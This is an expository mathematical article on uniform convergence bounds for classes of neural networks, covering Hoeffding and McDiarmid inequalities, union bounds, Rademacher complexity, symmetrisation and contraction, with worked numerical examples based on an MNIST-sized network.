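# How closely training loss tracks expected loss, uniformly over a class of deep networks

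## The gap between training loss and expected loss for a whole class of networks

Statistical learning theory studies when a rule fitted to a finite sample works on new data, and much of it concerns uniform convergence. A network's training loss is its average loss on the examples used to train it, and its expected loss is its average loss on new examples. A uniform convergence theorem bounds the gap between the two for every network in a class at once. Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis developed the basic tools around 1970 for classifiers in general, and later authors extended them to neural networks. In the usual form, the gap is at most a constant divided by the square root of the number of training examples, and the probability of a larger gap is exponentially small.

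### Networks, losses and risks

A feedforward network sends an input vector $x$ through $L$ layers in turn. Layer $l$ multiplies its input by a weight matrix $W_l$ and adds a vector of constants $c_l$, the biases. Every layer except the last then applies a fixed nonlinear function $\sigma$ to each coordinate, most often the ReLU, $\sigma(t)=\max(t,0)$. With three layers the network computes

$$f(x) = W_3\,\sigma\big(W_2\,\sigma(W_1x+c_1)+c_2\big)+c_3 .$$

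The coordinates passed between layers are called hidden units. The width $m$ is the largest number of units in any hidden layer, the depth is $L$, and $p$ is the total number of weights and biases. Conventions for depth vary; Petersen and Zech's textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) counts only hidden layers, which gives $L-1$. Training changes the parameters but not the architecture, so an architecture determines a set of functions, one for each setting of the parameters. A network class $\mathcal F$ is that set, or the part of it that satisfies some further limit on the weights.

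A loss function $\ell(f(x),y)$ measures how bad the output $f(x)$ is when the right answer is $y$. Suppose that it always lies between 0 and $b$. Given training examples $(x_1,y_1),\dots,(x_n,y_n)$, the empirical risk and the population risk of $f$ are

$$\hat r_n(f)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \ell(f(x_i),y_i),\qquad r(f)=\mathbb E\,\ell(f(x),y),$$

where the expectation runs over a fresh example $(x,y)$. The standing assumption is that the $n$ training examples and the fresh one are independent draws from a single distribution. Nothing else about that distribution matters for the results below, which may seem too good to be true, since some inputs could be so rare that the sample contains none of them. Petersen and Zech answer with the case of someone who learns to predict the quality of coffee from past tastings but never buys cheap coffee. Such a person learns nothing about cheap coffee and loses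 little by it, because cheap coffee will hardly ever come up. The answer depends on the future resembling the past, and they concede that even the independence of the examples is often doubtful in practice.

A small network makes the later numbers concrete. It takes 784 inputs, the pixels of a 28 by 28 grey image, has two hidden layers of 100 ReLU units and produces one output. Each unit has one weight per input and one bias, so the count, by a formula that Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, gives for general architectures, is

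$$p = 100\cdot 785 + 100\cdot 101 + 1\cdot 101 = 88{,}701 .$$

There are $n=60{,}000$ training images, as in the MNIST collection of handwritten digits, with labels $y=\pm1$ that mark, for example, whether a digit is odd or even. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, dividing them by 28 gives every input vector a length of at most 1. The network predicts the sign of its output $f(x)$, so the margin $y f(x)$ is positive exactly when the prediction is correct.

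The loss for this network is the ramp loss, which equals 1 when the margin $yf(x)$ is zero or negative, 0 when the margin is at least a chosen $\gamma>0$, and $1-yf(x)/\gamma$ in between. It lies in $[0,1]$, so $b=1$. The 0–1 error also lies in $[0,1]$, but it jumps when the margin crosses zero, while the ramp loss changes by at most $1/\gamma$ times the change in the output. The ramp loss is never smaller than the 0–1 error, so a bound on the population ramp risk also bounds the true error rate. The empirical ramp risk is at most the fraction of training images with margin below $\gamma$. Cross-entropy, the loss that most practitioners minimise, has no upper limit, so the next inequality does not apply to it without some modification.

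### One network, chosen before the data

Fix a network $f$ before seeing any examples. Its losses on the $n$ examples are then independent random numbers between 0 and $b$, each with mean $r(f)$, and their average should be close to that mean. Wassily Hoeffding proved in 1963 how close:

$$\mathbb P\big(r(f) > \hat r_n(f)+s\big)\le e^{-2ns^2/b^2}\quad\text{for every } s>0 .$$

*User-friendly introduction to PAC-Bayes bounds* (Alquier, 2021) gives the short proof. For any $t>0$, the inequality $r(f)-\hat r_n(f)>s$ holds exactly when $e^{nt(r(f)-\hat r_n(f))}>e^{nts}$. By Markov's inequality, the probability of this event is at most the expected value of $e^{nt(r(f)-\hat r_n(f))}$ divided by $e^{nts}$. Because the losses are independent, the expected value factors into $n$ terms, and a lemma of Hoeffding's bounds each by $e^{t^2b^2/8}$. The probability is therefore at most $e^{nt^2b^2/8-nts}$.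 Choosing $t=4s/b^2$ minimizes the exponent and gives the bound $e^{-2ns^2/b^2}$.

Setting the right-hand side equal to $\delta$ and solving for $s$ gives the more familiar version. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$r(f)\le \hat r_n(f)+b\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{2n}} .$$

For a loss in $[0,1]$, with $n=60{,}000$ and $\delta=0.01$, the last term is about 0.006. So if the example network, with weights fixed in advance, misclassifies 10% of the training images, its true error rate is at most 10.6% with 99% confidence. The bound does not depend on the number of parameters. The two-sided version, which also limits how far the empirical risk can exceed the population risk, replaces $1/\delta$ with $2/\delta$.

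The error term shrinks as $1/\sqrt{n}$, so four times as many examples halve it. Because the tail is exponential, the error term grows slowly as $\delta$ shrinks. Going from $\delta=0.01$ to $\delta=10^{-6}$ raises it only from 0.006 to 0.011. Chebyshev's inequality, which uses only the variance of the loss, also scales as $1/\sqrt{n}$, but it gives 0.02 at the first level and 2.04 at the second, which is useless because an error rate cannot be off by more than 1. The exponential tail keeps the error term small even when $\delta$ is very small, which makes it possible to treat many networks at once.

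For a fixed network whose loss has variance $v>0$, no proof can improve the $1/\sqrt n$ rate to something faster, such as $1/n$. By the central limit theorem, $\sqrt n\,(\hat r_n(f)-r(f))$ approaches a normal distribution with mean zero and variance $v$. For large $n$, the gap therefore exceeds $\sqrt{v/n}$ about 32% of the time, so it cannot shrink faster than $1/\sqrt n$ with probability approaching one. The constant can improve, however. For a network with a true error rate of one half, the normal approximation puts the 99% error at about 0.0047, not far from Hoeffding's 0.0062. At a true error rate of 2%, the same approximation gives 0.0013, and Hoeffding's figure is nearly five times as large. Maurer and Pontil's *Empirical Bernstein Bounds and Sample Variance Penalization* (2009) identifies this as the drawback of Hoeffding's inequality: the interval has the same width for every predictor,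 whatever its variance. Still, according to Bentkus's *On Hoeffding's inequalities* (2004), nobody improved on Hoeffding's general bounds for bounded sums until 1995, when Michel Talagrand inserted some missing factors.

### Why a trained network is different

None of this applies to the trained network, because its weights depend on all $n$ examples. Its losses on those examples are therefore no longer independent, and their expected value is no longer $r(f)$, so the step of the proof that factors the expectation fails. For example, a network that stored all 60,000 images with their labels and guessed on everything else would have an empirical risk of 0 and a true error rate of one half.

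Memorisation is an extreme case. Merely selecting a network for its low training loss can make that loss lower than its expected loss. Abu-Mostafa illustrates this with coins in his lecture slides. The probability that a fair coin lands heads ten times in a row is 1/1024, about 0.1%. If a thousand people each toss a coin ten times, the chance that at least one of them sees ten heads is about 62%, even though all the coins are fair.

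Suppose that each of 1,000 classifiers labels every possible image by its own toss of a fair coin, so that all of them have a true error rate of one half, and that we test them on 100 labelled images. A given classifier gets 66 or more right with probability about 0.0009, but the chance that at least one of the thousand does so is about 59%. When that happens, applying Hoeffding's inequality to the best scorer, with $n=100$ and $\delta=0.01$, gives a true error of at most $0.34+0.152=0.492$. We would therefore falsely conclude that the best scorer beats chance more than half the time, despite a stated confidence of 99%.

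In practice, researchers usually estimate expected error on a test set. A trained network is fixed before it is tested on 10,000 new images, so Hoeffding's inequality applies, and with high probability the network's error on them is within 0.015 of its expected error. This bound covers only that one network, requires data held out from training, and does not explain why training loss should be close to expected loss. When researchers apply the fixed-classifier formula to training data, it is only a rule of thumb, and they have to check its reliability separately. The simulations in *When Is Accuracy Evidence?* (2026) treat it this way.

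### The uniform deviation

The remedy is to stop asking about one network and ask about the worst one. The uniform deviation of a class $\mathcal F$ is

$$Z_n=\sup_{f\in\mathcal F}\big|r(f)-\hat r_n(f)\big| ,$$

the largest gap between the two risks over all the networks in the class. Whichever network training selects, by whatever algorithm and with whatever use of the data, its gap is at most $Z_n$ so long as the network belongs to $\mathcal F$. A bound on $Z_n$ therefore needs no account of the training procedure. This is a crude device, since it guards against networks that no sensible algorithm would ever pick, and Bartlett, Montanari and Rakhlin (2021), in *Deep learning*, a survey of the statistical theory, use that very word for it. They add that in many settings nobody can improve on it by more than a constant factor without stronger assumptions.

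Control of $Z_n$ also settles how good the selected network is compared with its rivals. Let $\hat f$ be an empirical risk minimiser, a network in $\mathcal F$ with the smallest possible training loss, and let $f^*$ be the network in $\mathcal F$ with the smallest population risk. The excess risk of $\hat f$ splits into three parts:

$$r(\hat f)-r(f^*)=\big[r(\hat f)-\hat r_n(\hat f)\big]+\big[\hat r_n(\hat f)-\hat r_n(f^*)\big]+\big[\hat r_n(f^*)-r(f^*)\big].$$

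The middle bracket cannot be positive, because $\hat f$ minimises the empirical risk. The first and third brackets are each at most $Z_n$, so the excess risk is at most $2Z_n$. The factor 2 is slightly loose, because $f^*$ does not depend on the sample and Hoeffding's inequality therefore bounds the third bracket directly. Only the first bracket is hard to bound. If training stops early with the empirical risk within $\tau$ of its minimum, the same argument gives $2Z_n+\tau$.

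For example, if $Z_n$ is 0.01 and the smallest empirical risk in the class is 0.03, then the population risk of the minimiser is at most 0.04, and no network in the class has a population risk below 0.02. This compares the minimiser only with other networks in $\mathcal F$. Enlarging the class may bring $f^*$ closer to the best predictor of any kind, but it cannot reduce $Z_n$.

The central limit theorem implies that $Z_n$ cannot shrink faster than $1/\sqrt n$ if even one network in the class has a loss with positive variance, because $Z_n$ is at least as large as that network's gap. The excess risk can shrink faster, because two networks that err on mostly the same examples have empirical risks that fluctuate together.

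### The union bound for finitely many networks

Bounding $Z_n$ is easy when the class has a finite number $M$ of members. If $Z_n>s$, then at least one of the $M$ networks has a gap larger than $s$. The probability that at least one of several events occurs is at most the sum of their probabilities, and the two-sided Hoeffding inequality bounds each of them:

$$\mathbb P(Z_n>s)\le\sum_{f\in\mathcal F}\mathbb P\big(|r(f)-\hat r_n(f)|>s\big)\le 2M e^{-2ns^2/b^2}.$$

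Setting the right-hand side equal to $\delta$ gives, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$Z_n\le b\sqrt{\frac{\log M+\log(2/\delta)}{2n}} .$$

The bound depends on the class size $M$ through its logarithm because Hoeffding's inequality has an exponential tail. The same argument with Chebyshev's inequality would put $M$ itself under the square root. With 1,000 networks, 60,000 examples and $\delta=0.01$, the Hoeffding bound on the gap is 0.010 and the Chebyshev bound is 0.65.

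For the thousand coin-tossing classifiers and their 100 images, the one-sided form of the bound adds 0.24 to the best score instead of 0.152. The winner's true error is then at most 0.58, a weak but correct bound. With more data, choosing among many classifiers loosens the bound only slightly. *Generalization*, a chapter of lecture notes from the University of Notre Dame, considers drawing 100 neural networks at random and keeping the one that fits best, without training any of them. With 60,000 examples, the bound on $Z_n$ is 0.009 for 100 networks and 0.013 for a million.

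For a finite class, the excess risk can fall faster than $Z_n$. Suppose that one of $M$ classifiers is always right, and that the learner returns some classifier with no errors on the sample. A classifier with true error above $s$ makes no mistakes on $n$ examples with probability at most $(1-s)^n\le e^{-sn}$. Zhao uses the union bound to show that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the returned classifier has true error at most $(\log M+\log(1/\delta))/n$. For $M=1{,}000$ and $n=60{,}000$ that is 0.0002, about fifty times smaller than the bound on $Z_n$. The argument only has to show that a classifier with large true error is unlikely to fit the sample perfectly, so it doesn't need to estimate every classifier's error.

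On a computer, the example network also belongs to a finite class. If each parameter takes 32 bits, there are at most $2^{32\cdot 88{,}701}$ different networks, so $\log M$ is about 1.97 million and the bound on $Z_n$ is 4.05. This bound is vacuous because the loss never exceeds 1. To bring it below 1, the parameters would have to take fewer than two bits each, and to bring it down to 0.1, the whole network would have to fit into about 1,700 bits. Zhao interprets $\log M$ as the length of a description of one member of the class, and a short description that fits many examples is unlikely to do so by luck.

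Part of the excess comes from the union bound, which adds up the failure probabilities as if no two networks ever failed on the same sample. Two networks that differ only in the last bit of one weight fail on almost the same samples, and the sum counts those samples twice. With real-valued weights, the class is infinite and the sum has no finite value. We can solve both problems by using the fact that similar networks have similar losses. One way is to cover the class with a finite list of representatives. Another is to measure how well the class's losses can match random signs, which is called the Rademacher complexity.

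## The basic theorem for bounded losses

The Rademacher complexity of a network class measures how closely the losses of its networks can follow a pattern of random signs. Let $\varepsilon_1,\dots,\varepsilon_n$ be independent of each other and of the data, each equal to $+1$ or $-1$ with probability one half. Two versions of the definition are in common use, as *Statistical Error Bounds for GANs with Nonlinear Objective Functionals* (2024) notes:

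$$R_n=\mathbb E\sup_{f\in\mathcal F}\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\varepsilon_i\,\ell(f(x_i),y_i),\qquad R_n^{\pm}=\mathbb E\sup_{f\in\mathcal F}\Big|\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\varepsilon_i\,\ell(f(x_i),y_i)\Big| .$$

Both expectations are over the signs and the data. The absolute-value version $R_n^\pm$ controls the uniform deviation $Z_n$. The one-sided version $R_n$ controls the largest amount by which population risk exceeds empirical risk, $Z_n^+=\sup_{f\in\mathcal F}(r(f)-\hat r_n(f))$, which is enough if the only concern is that a trained network will do worse on new data than on the training data.

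Suppose that the examples are independent draws from one distribution, that the loss lies in $[0,b]$, and that $\mathcal F$ does not depend on the data. Then each of these inequalities holds with probability at least $1-\delta$:

$$Z_n\le 2R_n^{\pm}+b\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{2n}},\qquad Z_n^+\le 2R_n+b\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{2n}} .$$

Only the complexity term depends on the class. For the example network, with $n=60{,}000$, $b=1$ and $\delta=0.01$, the last term is 0.0062, as in Hoeffding's inequality for a single network chosen in advance.

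The one-sided inequality also yields a bound on $Z_n$. Since $-\varepsilon_i$ has the same distribution as $\varepsilon_i$, replacing every loss by its negative leaves $R_n$ unchanged. Applying the inequality to the losses and to their negatives, each with failure probability $\delta/2$, gives $Z_n\le 2R_n+b\sqrt{\log(2/\delta)/(2n)}$. In the example this raises the last term from 0.0062 to 0.0066, which is usually better than using $R_n^\pm$ in place of $R_n$, because $R_n^\pm$ can be noticeably larger. For a class with one network, $R_n=0$ while $R_n^\pm$ is of order $1/\sqrt n$. In general $R_n\le R_n^\pm\le 2R_n+b/\sqrt n$, so $R_n$ tends to zero exactly when $R_n^\pm$ does.

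### Bounded differences

Colin McDiarmid's inequality of 1989 extends Hoeffding's from averages to other functions of independent variables. Let $\phi(z_1,\dots,z_n)$ be a function that changes by at most $c_i$ when only $z_i$ changes. Then for every $s>0$

$$\mathbb P\big(\phi\ge\mathbb E\phi+s\big)\le \exp\Big(-\frac{2s^2}{\sum_i c_i^2}\Big).$$

The uniform deviation is such a function of the examples $z_i=(x_i,y_i)$. Replace one example by another. For each network $f$ the population risk stays put and the empirical risk moves by at most $b/n$, so the gap between them moves by at most $b/n$. The largest of many numbers cannot move further than the one that moves most, and so $Z_n$ also moves by at most $b/n$. The sum of the $c_i^2$ is $n\cdot(b/n)^2=b^2/n$, and

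$$\mathbb P\big(Z_n\ge\mathbb E Z_n+s\big)\le e^{-2ns^2/b^2}.$$

The same bound holds for the probability that $Z_n$ falls below its mean by $s$, and for $Z_n^+$.

The proof of McDiarmid's inequality follows the proof of Hoeffding's. Reveal the examples one at a time, and let $D_i$ be the change in the expected value of $\phi$ when $z_i$ comes to light. These changes add up to $\phi-\mathbb E\phi$. Given the first $i-1$ examples, $D_i$ has mean zero. It also lies in an interval of length at most $c_i$, because the remaining examples have the same distribution whatever $z_i$ turns out to be. Hoeffding's lemma therefore bounds the conditional expected value of $e^{tD_i}$ by $e^{t^2c_i^2/8}$. Multiplying the $n$ factors gives

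$$\mathbb E\,e^{t(\phi-\mathbb E\phi)}\le e^{t^2\sum_i c_i^2/8},$$

which is the form that *Uniform Generalization Bounds on Data-Dependent Hypothesis Sets* (2024) uses. Markov's inequality with $t=4s/\sum_i c_i^2$ finishes the argument.

McDiarmid's inequality limits how far the uniform deviation can exceed its mean, and the limit doesn't depend on the number of networks in the class. With 60,000 images and a loss in $[0,1]$, the uniform deviation over all settings of the 88,701 parameters exceeds its mean by more than 0.0062 with probability at most 1%. The union bound, applied to the same class with 32-bit weights, bounded the deviation itself by 4.05, which is vacuous because the deviation can't exceed 1. However, McDiarmid's inequality doesn't bound the mean, which could be close to 1 for a rich class.

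The constants in this step are easy to get wrong. In *Networks with Finite VC Dimension*, Kůrková and Sanguineti (2025) allow each example to change the empirical risk by $2b/n$. Two losses in $[0,b]$ differ by at most $b$, so $b/n$ is enough, and the larger value makes the exponent four times smaller than necessary. They also omit the factor 2 that the two-sided inequality needs to cover both tails. A single fair coin toss is a counterexample to their version. If $\phi$ is $+\tfrac12$ for heads and $-\tfrac12$ for tails, then $c_1=1$ and $\phi$ always differs from its mean by more than 0.49, but the formula without the factor gives a probability of at most 0.62. Neither mistake affects their limits as $n$ grows.

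### A second sample and random signs

We still have to bound the mean of $Z_n$, which is difficult because it involves the population risk, and this depends on an unknown distribution. Symmetrisation removes the population risk by introducing a second sample $z_1',\dots,z_n'$ from the same distribution, independent of the first. This sample exists only in the proof and is usually called the ghost sample, as the lecture notes *Rademacher complexity* mention.

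Write $\hat r_n'(f)$ for the average loss of $f$ on the ghost sample. Its expected value is $r(f)$, so

$$\mathbb E Z_n=\mathbb E\sup_{f\in\mathcal F}\big|\mathbb E'[\hat r_n'(f)-\hat r_n(f)]\big|\le\mathbb E\sup_{f\in\mathcal F}\big|\hat r_n'(f)-\hat r_n(f)\big|,$$

where $\mathbb E'$ averages over the ghost sample only. The inequality holds because averaging first and then taking the largest value can never give more than taking the largest value each time and then averaging. The difference on the right is an average of $n$ terms, $\ell(f(x_i'),y_i')-\ell(f(x_i),y_i)$. Swapping $z_i$ with $z_i'$ reverses the sign of the $i$-th term and leaves the joint distribution of the two samples as it was. One can therefore multiply each term by $\varepsilon_i$ without changing the expected value. The triangle inequality then separates the two samples, each contributes $R_n^\pm$, and $\mathbb EZ_n\le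 2R_n^\pm$. The same steps without the absolute values give $\mathbb E Z_n^+\le 2R_n$. Together with the bounded-differences step, this proves the theorem.

We can compute $\mathbb EZ_n$ exactly for a class of two classifiers, one that labels every image $+1$ and one that labels every image $-1$. The loss is the 0–1 error, and the two labels are equally likely. The two training errors sum to 1 and both expected errors are $1/2$, so the gaps between training and expected error are equal and opposite, and $Z_n$ is half the absolute value of the average training label. Let $a_n=\mathbb E\,|\frac1n\sum_i\varepsilon_i|$, which is about $0.8/\sqrt n$. Then $\mathbb EZ_n=a_n/2$.

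To find $R_n$, write the two losses as $(1-y)/2$ and $(1+y)/2$. The larger of the two signed averages is

$$\frac12\cdot\frac1n\sum_i\varepsilon_i+\frac12\,\Big|\frac1n\sum_i\varepsilon_iy_i\Big| .$$

The left-hand part has mean zero, and $\varepsilon_iy_i$ is again a random sign, so $R_n=a_n/2$. The theorem's bound on the mean is then $2R_n=a_n$, exactly twice the true mean. For large $n$, introducing the ghost sample loosens the bound by a factor of $\sqrt2$, and separating the samples with the triangle inequality loosens it by another. A similar computation gives $R_n^\pm=a_n$, so the absolute-value version overstates the mean by a factor of four. With 60,000 images, the true mean is 0.0016 and the two bounds are 0.0033 and 0.0065.

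The overstatement grows when the labels are unbalanced. If only 2% of images have the label $-1$, the mean of $Z_n$ drops to about 0.0005. But $\varepsilon_iy_i$ is a random sign whatever the distribution of $y_i$, so $2R_n$ remains 0.0033, about seven times the mean of $Z_n$.

At the other extreme, the class can produce any pattern of right and wrong answers on the training images. For any choice of signs, some network in the class then errs exactly where $\varepsilon_i=+1$. Its signed average is the share of plus signs, whose expected value is $R_n=\tfrac12$, so the bound $2R_n=1$ is useless.

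For a class of $M$ networks, *Rademacher complexity* bounds $R_n$ with a lemma of Pascal Massart's. The signed average of one network's losses has a tail no heavier than that of a normal variable, and the expected maximum of $M$ such averages is at most the root mean square loss times $\sqrt{2\log M/n}$. Subtracting $b/2$ from every loss changes neither $R_n$ nor any gap, and it makes the root mean square at most $b/2$, so $2R_n\le b\sqrt{2\log M/n}$. This gives the same rate as the union bound but a worse constant. With 1,000 networks and 60,000 examples, the whole bound on $Z_n^+$ is 0.021, about twice what the union bound gave.

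The gain comes with classes whose members resemble each other, because near-copies of a network add almost nothing to a supremum.

### From the loss to the network's output

The complexity $R_n$ concerns losses, while limits on width or weights constrain the network's outputs. The contraction lemma, which goes back to Michel Ledoux and Michel Talagrand, connects the two. Let $R_n(\mathcal F)$ be the one-sided complexity of the outputs, with $f(x_i)$ in place of $\ell(f(x_i),y_i)$. If the loss changes by at most $\Lambda$ times the change in the output, then

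$$R_n\le\Lambda\,R_n(\mathcal F).$$

The proof replaces losses by outputs one example at a time. Fix the data and all signs except $\varepsilon_n$, and let $u(f)$ be the signed sum of the first $n-1$ losses of $f$. Write $\ell_n(v)$ for the loss on the last example when the output is $v$. Averaging over the two values of $\varepsilon_n$ gives

$$\tfrac12\sup_{f,f'}\big[u(f)+u(f')+\ell_n(f(x_n))-\ell_n(f'(x_n))\big]\le\tfrac12\sup_{f,f'}\big[u(f)+u(f')+\Lambda\,|f(x_n)-f'(x_n)|\big].$$

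Swapping $f$ and $f'$ leaves $u(f)+u(f')$ unchanged, so we can drop the absolute value without changing the supremum. This gives the average over $\varepsilon_n$ of $\sup_f[u(f)+\varepsilon_n\Lambda f(x_n)]$, where the output has replaced the loss. Repeating this for the other $n-1$ examples proves the lemma.

The ramp loss has $\Lambda=1/\gamma$. So with probability at least $1-\delta$, every network in the class satisfies

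$$\mathbb P\big(yf(x)\le0\big)\le\hat r_n(f)+\frac2\gamma R_n(\mathcal F)+\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{2n}},$$

where $\hat r_n(f)$ is the empirical ramp risk. To get an error term below 0.1 for the example network, one has to show that $R_n(\mathcal F)/\gamma$ is below 0.047. Other losses fit the same scheme. For squared loss with outputs and targets in $[-1,1]$, $\Lambda=4$ and $b=4$. Cross-entropy for two classes, $\log(1+e^{-yf(x)})$, has $\Lambda=1$, and it becomes a bounded loss once the outputs are. If $|f(x)|$ never exceeds 10, then $b$ is about 10 and the tail term is 0.062.

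The lemma is weaker with absolute values. *Rademacher and Gaussian Complexities* (Bartlett and Mendelson, 2002) states it with an extra factor of 2 and requires the loss to be zero when the output is zero. Some such condition is necessary. For example, if the class contains only the network that always outputs 0, and the loss is 1 at every output, then the absolute-value complexity is 0 for the outputs and $a_n$ for the losses. The ramp loss is 1 at output zero, so Bartlett and Mendelson subtract that value in their general risk bound, and their tail term becomes $\sqrt{8\log(2/\delta)/n}$, or 0.027 in the running example. *Error Analysis of Deep Learning* (Jiao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) keeps the condition for the one-sided lemma, though that lemma's proof does not use it.

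Published bounds also scale the complexity differently, which matters when comparing them. Bartlett and Mendelson use $2/n$ instead of $1/n$. In the notation used here, the complexity term of their margin bound is $4R_n^\pm(\mathcal F)/\gamma$, which is twice the term above when the class contains the negative of each of its networks.

Linear predictors show the theorem at its best. Let $\mathcal F$ contain the functions $f(x)=\langle w,x\rangle$ with $\|w\|\le B$, and let every input have length at most 1. For fixed data and signs, the best $w$ points along $\sum_i\varepsilon_ix_i$ and has length $B$, so the supremum is $\frac Bn\big\|\sum_i\varepsilon_ix_i\big\|$. As in *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026), the mean of a norm is at most the square root of the mean of its square. Expanding the square gives terms $\varepsilon_i\varepsilon_j\langle x_i,x_j\rangle$, which have mean zero when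 $i\ne j$. Hence

$$R_n(\mathcal F)\le\frac Bn\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^n\|x_i\|^2}\le\frac{B}{\sqrt n}.$$

The result does not depend on the number of input coordinates. Bartlett and Mendelson apply the same computation to kernel methods, which are linear in a feature space that may have infinitely many dimensions.

With $B=10$, $\gamma=1$ and the 60,000 images, the complexity term is 0.082 and the tail term is 0.006. If 5% of the training images have margin below 1, the true error rate is at most 13.8% with 99% confidence.

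This calculation assumes that we chose $B=10$ before seeing the data, but the length of $w$ is known only after training. The usual fix is to apply the theorem to every class $\|w\|\le k$, for $k=1,2,3,\dots$, with failure probabilities $\delta_k=6\delta/(\pi^2k^2)$. These add up to $\delta$, so all the bounds hold at once with probability at least $1-\delta$, and the bound for $k=10$ applies to a classifier with $\|w\|=9.3$. The tail term rises from 0.0062 to 0.0090, and the final bound is 14.1%. Bartlett and Mendelson use the same method to choose the slope of the loss after seeing the data.

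### Estimating the complexity from the data

The complexity $R_n$ still contains an average over the unknown distribution. The empirical Rademacher complexity $\hat R_n$ averages over the signs only, with the training examples held fixed, and one can in principle compute it. Consider the quantity $Z_n^+-2\hat R_n$. By symmetrisation its mean is at most zero. Changing one example moves $Z_n^+$ by at most $b/n$ and $2\hat R_n$ by at most $2b/n$, so McDiarmid's inequality with $c_i=3b/n$ gives, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

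$$Z_n^+\le2\hat R_n+3b\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{2n}} .$$

In the example the last term is 0.019 instead of 0.006, but the bound adapts to the data. For linear predictors it contains the actual lengths of the images instead of their upper limit of 1, and many digit images are much shorter than that after the division by 28.

Bartlett and Mendelson show that the supremum for a single draw of signs and data concentrates around $R_n$, so one draw is nearly enough to estimate it. For a loss in $[0,1]$ and 60,000 examples, the supremum lies within 0.013 of $R_n$ with probability at least 99%. Bartlett and Mendelson also discuss the maximum discrepancy $\hat D$, a relative of $\hat R_n$ that needs no random signs. It is the largest amount by which any network's error on one half of the training set exceeds its error on the other half. By an argument they credit to Bartlett, Boucheron and Lugosi,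 $Z_n^+$ is at most $\hat D$ plus the same tail term, $3b\sqrt{\log(1/\delta)/(2n)}$.

For the 0–1 error, we can compute $\hat D$ by training on corrupted labels. We reverse the labels of the first half and let $\hat e$ be the smallest error that any network in the class achieves on the altered set. Then $\hat D=1-2\hat e$. If $\hat e=0.45$, then $\hat D=0.10$ and the gap between true and training error is at most 0.12 for every network in the class. If some network fits the altered labels perfectly, $\hat D=1$.

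Bartlett and Mendelson warn that the optimisation is hard for the classes of most interest. For neural networks, the search can also fail to find the minimum. Gradient descent that stalls at 45% error may have missed a network with lower error, which would make $\hat D$ larger. An imperfect search therefore underestimates $\hat D$, but the inequality needs a value at least as large as the true one. Researchers avoid the search by proving upper limits on $\hat R_n$, either from the number of parameters or from the size of the weights.

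### The converse

So far the complexity is a sufficient condition for a small uniform deviation. For bounded losses it is also necessary, by an argument that runs symmetrisation backwards. Subtract from each loss its expected value $r(f)$ and add it back. The triangle inequality gives

$$R_n^\pm\le\mathbb E\sup_{f\in\mathcal F}\Big|\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\varepsilon_i\big(\ell(f(x_i),y_i)-r(f)\big)\Big|+b\,a_n .$$

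For fixed signs, split the sum into the examples with $\varepsilon_i=+1$ and those with $\varepsilon_i=-1$. Each partial sum has an expected supremum no larger than that of the full sum without signs, because adding further independent terms with mean zero cannot lower it. The expected supremum on the right is therefore at most $2\,\mathbb EZ_n$, and since $a_n\le1/\sqrt n$,

$$\tfrac12R_n^\pm-\frac{b}{2\sqrt n}\le\mathbb EZ_n\le2R_n^\pm .$$

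Bartlett and colleagues state the result for losses in $[0,1]$ with $\sqrt{\log2/(2n)}$, about $0.59/\sqrt n$, in place of $1/(2\sqrt n)$.

The complexity thus determines the mean of $Z_n$ up to a factor of four and a term of order $1/\sqrt n$. For example, if a class has $R_n^\pm=0.2$ with 60,000 examples, then $\mathbb EZ_n$ is at least 0.098. By the lower tail of McDiarmid's inequality, $Z_n$ exceeds 0.09 with probability at least 99%, so no proof can give a uniform bound of 0.09 or less that holds with probability above 1%. If $R_n$ stays away from zero as $n$ grows, then so does $Z_n$. The tail term goes to zero for every class, so whether uniform convergence holds depends only on the complexity.

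The lower bound gives no information when $R_n^\pm$ is of order $1/\sqrt n$. For the two constant classifiers, the bound's left side is negative, which is consistent with the sevenfold overstatement found for unbalanced labels. The variance of the losses matters in that range, and $R_n$ does not measure it.

The contraction lemma has no converse of this kind. Multiplying all outputs of a network class by 1,000 multiplies $R_n(\mathcal F)$ by 1,000 but leaves every 0–1 error unchanged, so the output complexity can be large while $Z_n$ for the loss in question is small. A large $Z_n$ also doesn't imply that the trained network has a large gap between training and expected loss, since training may never reach a network with a large gap.

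### With probability approaching one

Many results hold "with probability approaching one" and do not name a $\delta$. We get such a statement by letting the failure probability $\delta_n$ tend to zero as the sample size $n$ grows. The error term is then $b\sqrt{\log(1/\delta_n)/(2n)}$, which vanishes exactly when $\log(1/\delta_n)$ grows more slowly than $n$. The table gives the error term for $b=1$.

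| $\delta_n$ | $n=60{,}000$ | $n=6{,}000{,}000$ | finite sum over $n$? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0062 | 0.0006 | no |
| $1/n$ | 0.0096 | 0.0011 | no |
| $1/n^2$ | 0.0135 | 0.0016 | yes |
| $e^{-\sqrt n}$ | 0.045 | 0.014 | yes |
| $e^{-n/100}$ | 0.071 | 0.071 | yes |

Making the failure probability polynomially small in $n$ increases the error term by only a factor of $\sqrt{\log n}$. With $\delta_n=e^{-n/100}$, the error term does not shrink as $n$ grows, so exponentially small failure probabilities are possible only for gaps of a fixed size. Kůrková and Sanguineti choose an intermediate deviation of $n^{-1/4}$, which is 0.064 for 60,000 examples. Their failure probability contains a factor of the form $e^{-c\sqrt n}$, multiplied by the number of ways the class can label $n$ points.

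A rate of exactly $1/\sqrt n$ with probability approaching one is out of reach. The central limit theorem, which already ruled out faster rates, also implies that $Z_n$ exceeds any given multiple of $1/\sqrt n$ with a probability that does not tend to zero, unless every loss in the class has zero variance. What does hold is slightly weaker. For any sequence $k_n$ that tends to infinity, however slowly, $Z_n\le2R_n^\pm+k_n/\sqrt n$ with probability approaching one. For classes that grow with the sample this restriction often disappears. Setting $s=R_n^\pm$ in McDiarmid's inequality gives

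$$\mathbb P\big(Z_n>3R_n^\pm\big)\le e^{-2n(R_n^\pm)^2/b^2},$$

and the right side tends to zero whenever $\sqrt n\,R_n^\pm$ tends to infinity. The deviation is then of the order of the complexity with probability approaching one, with no extra factor.

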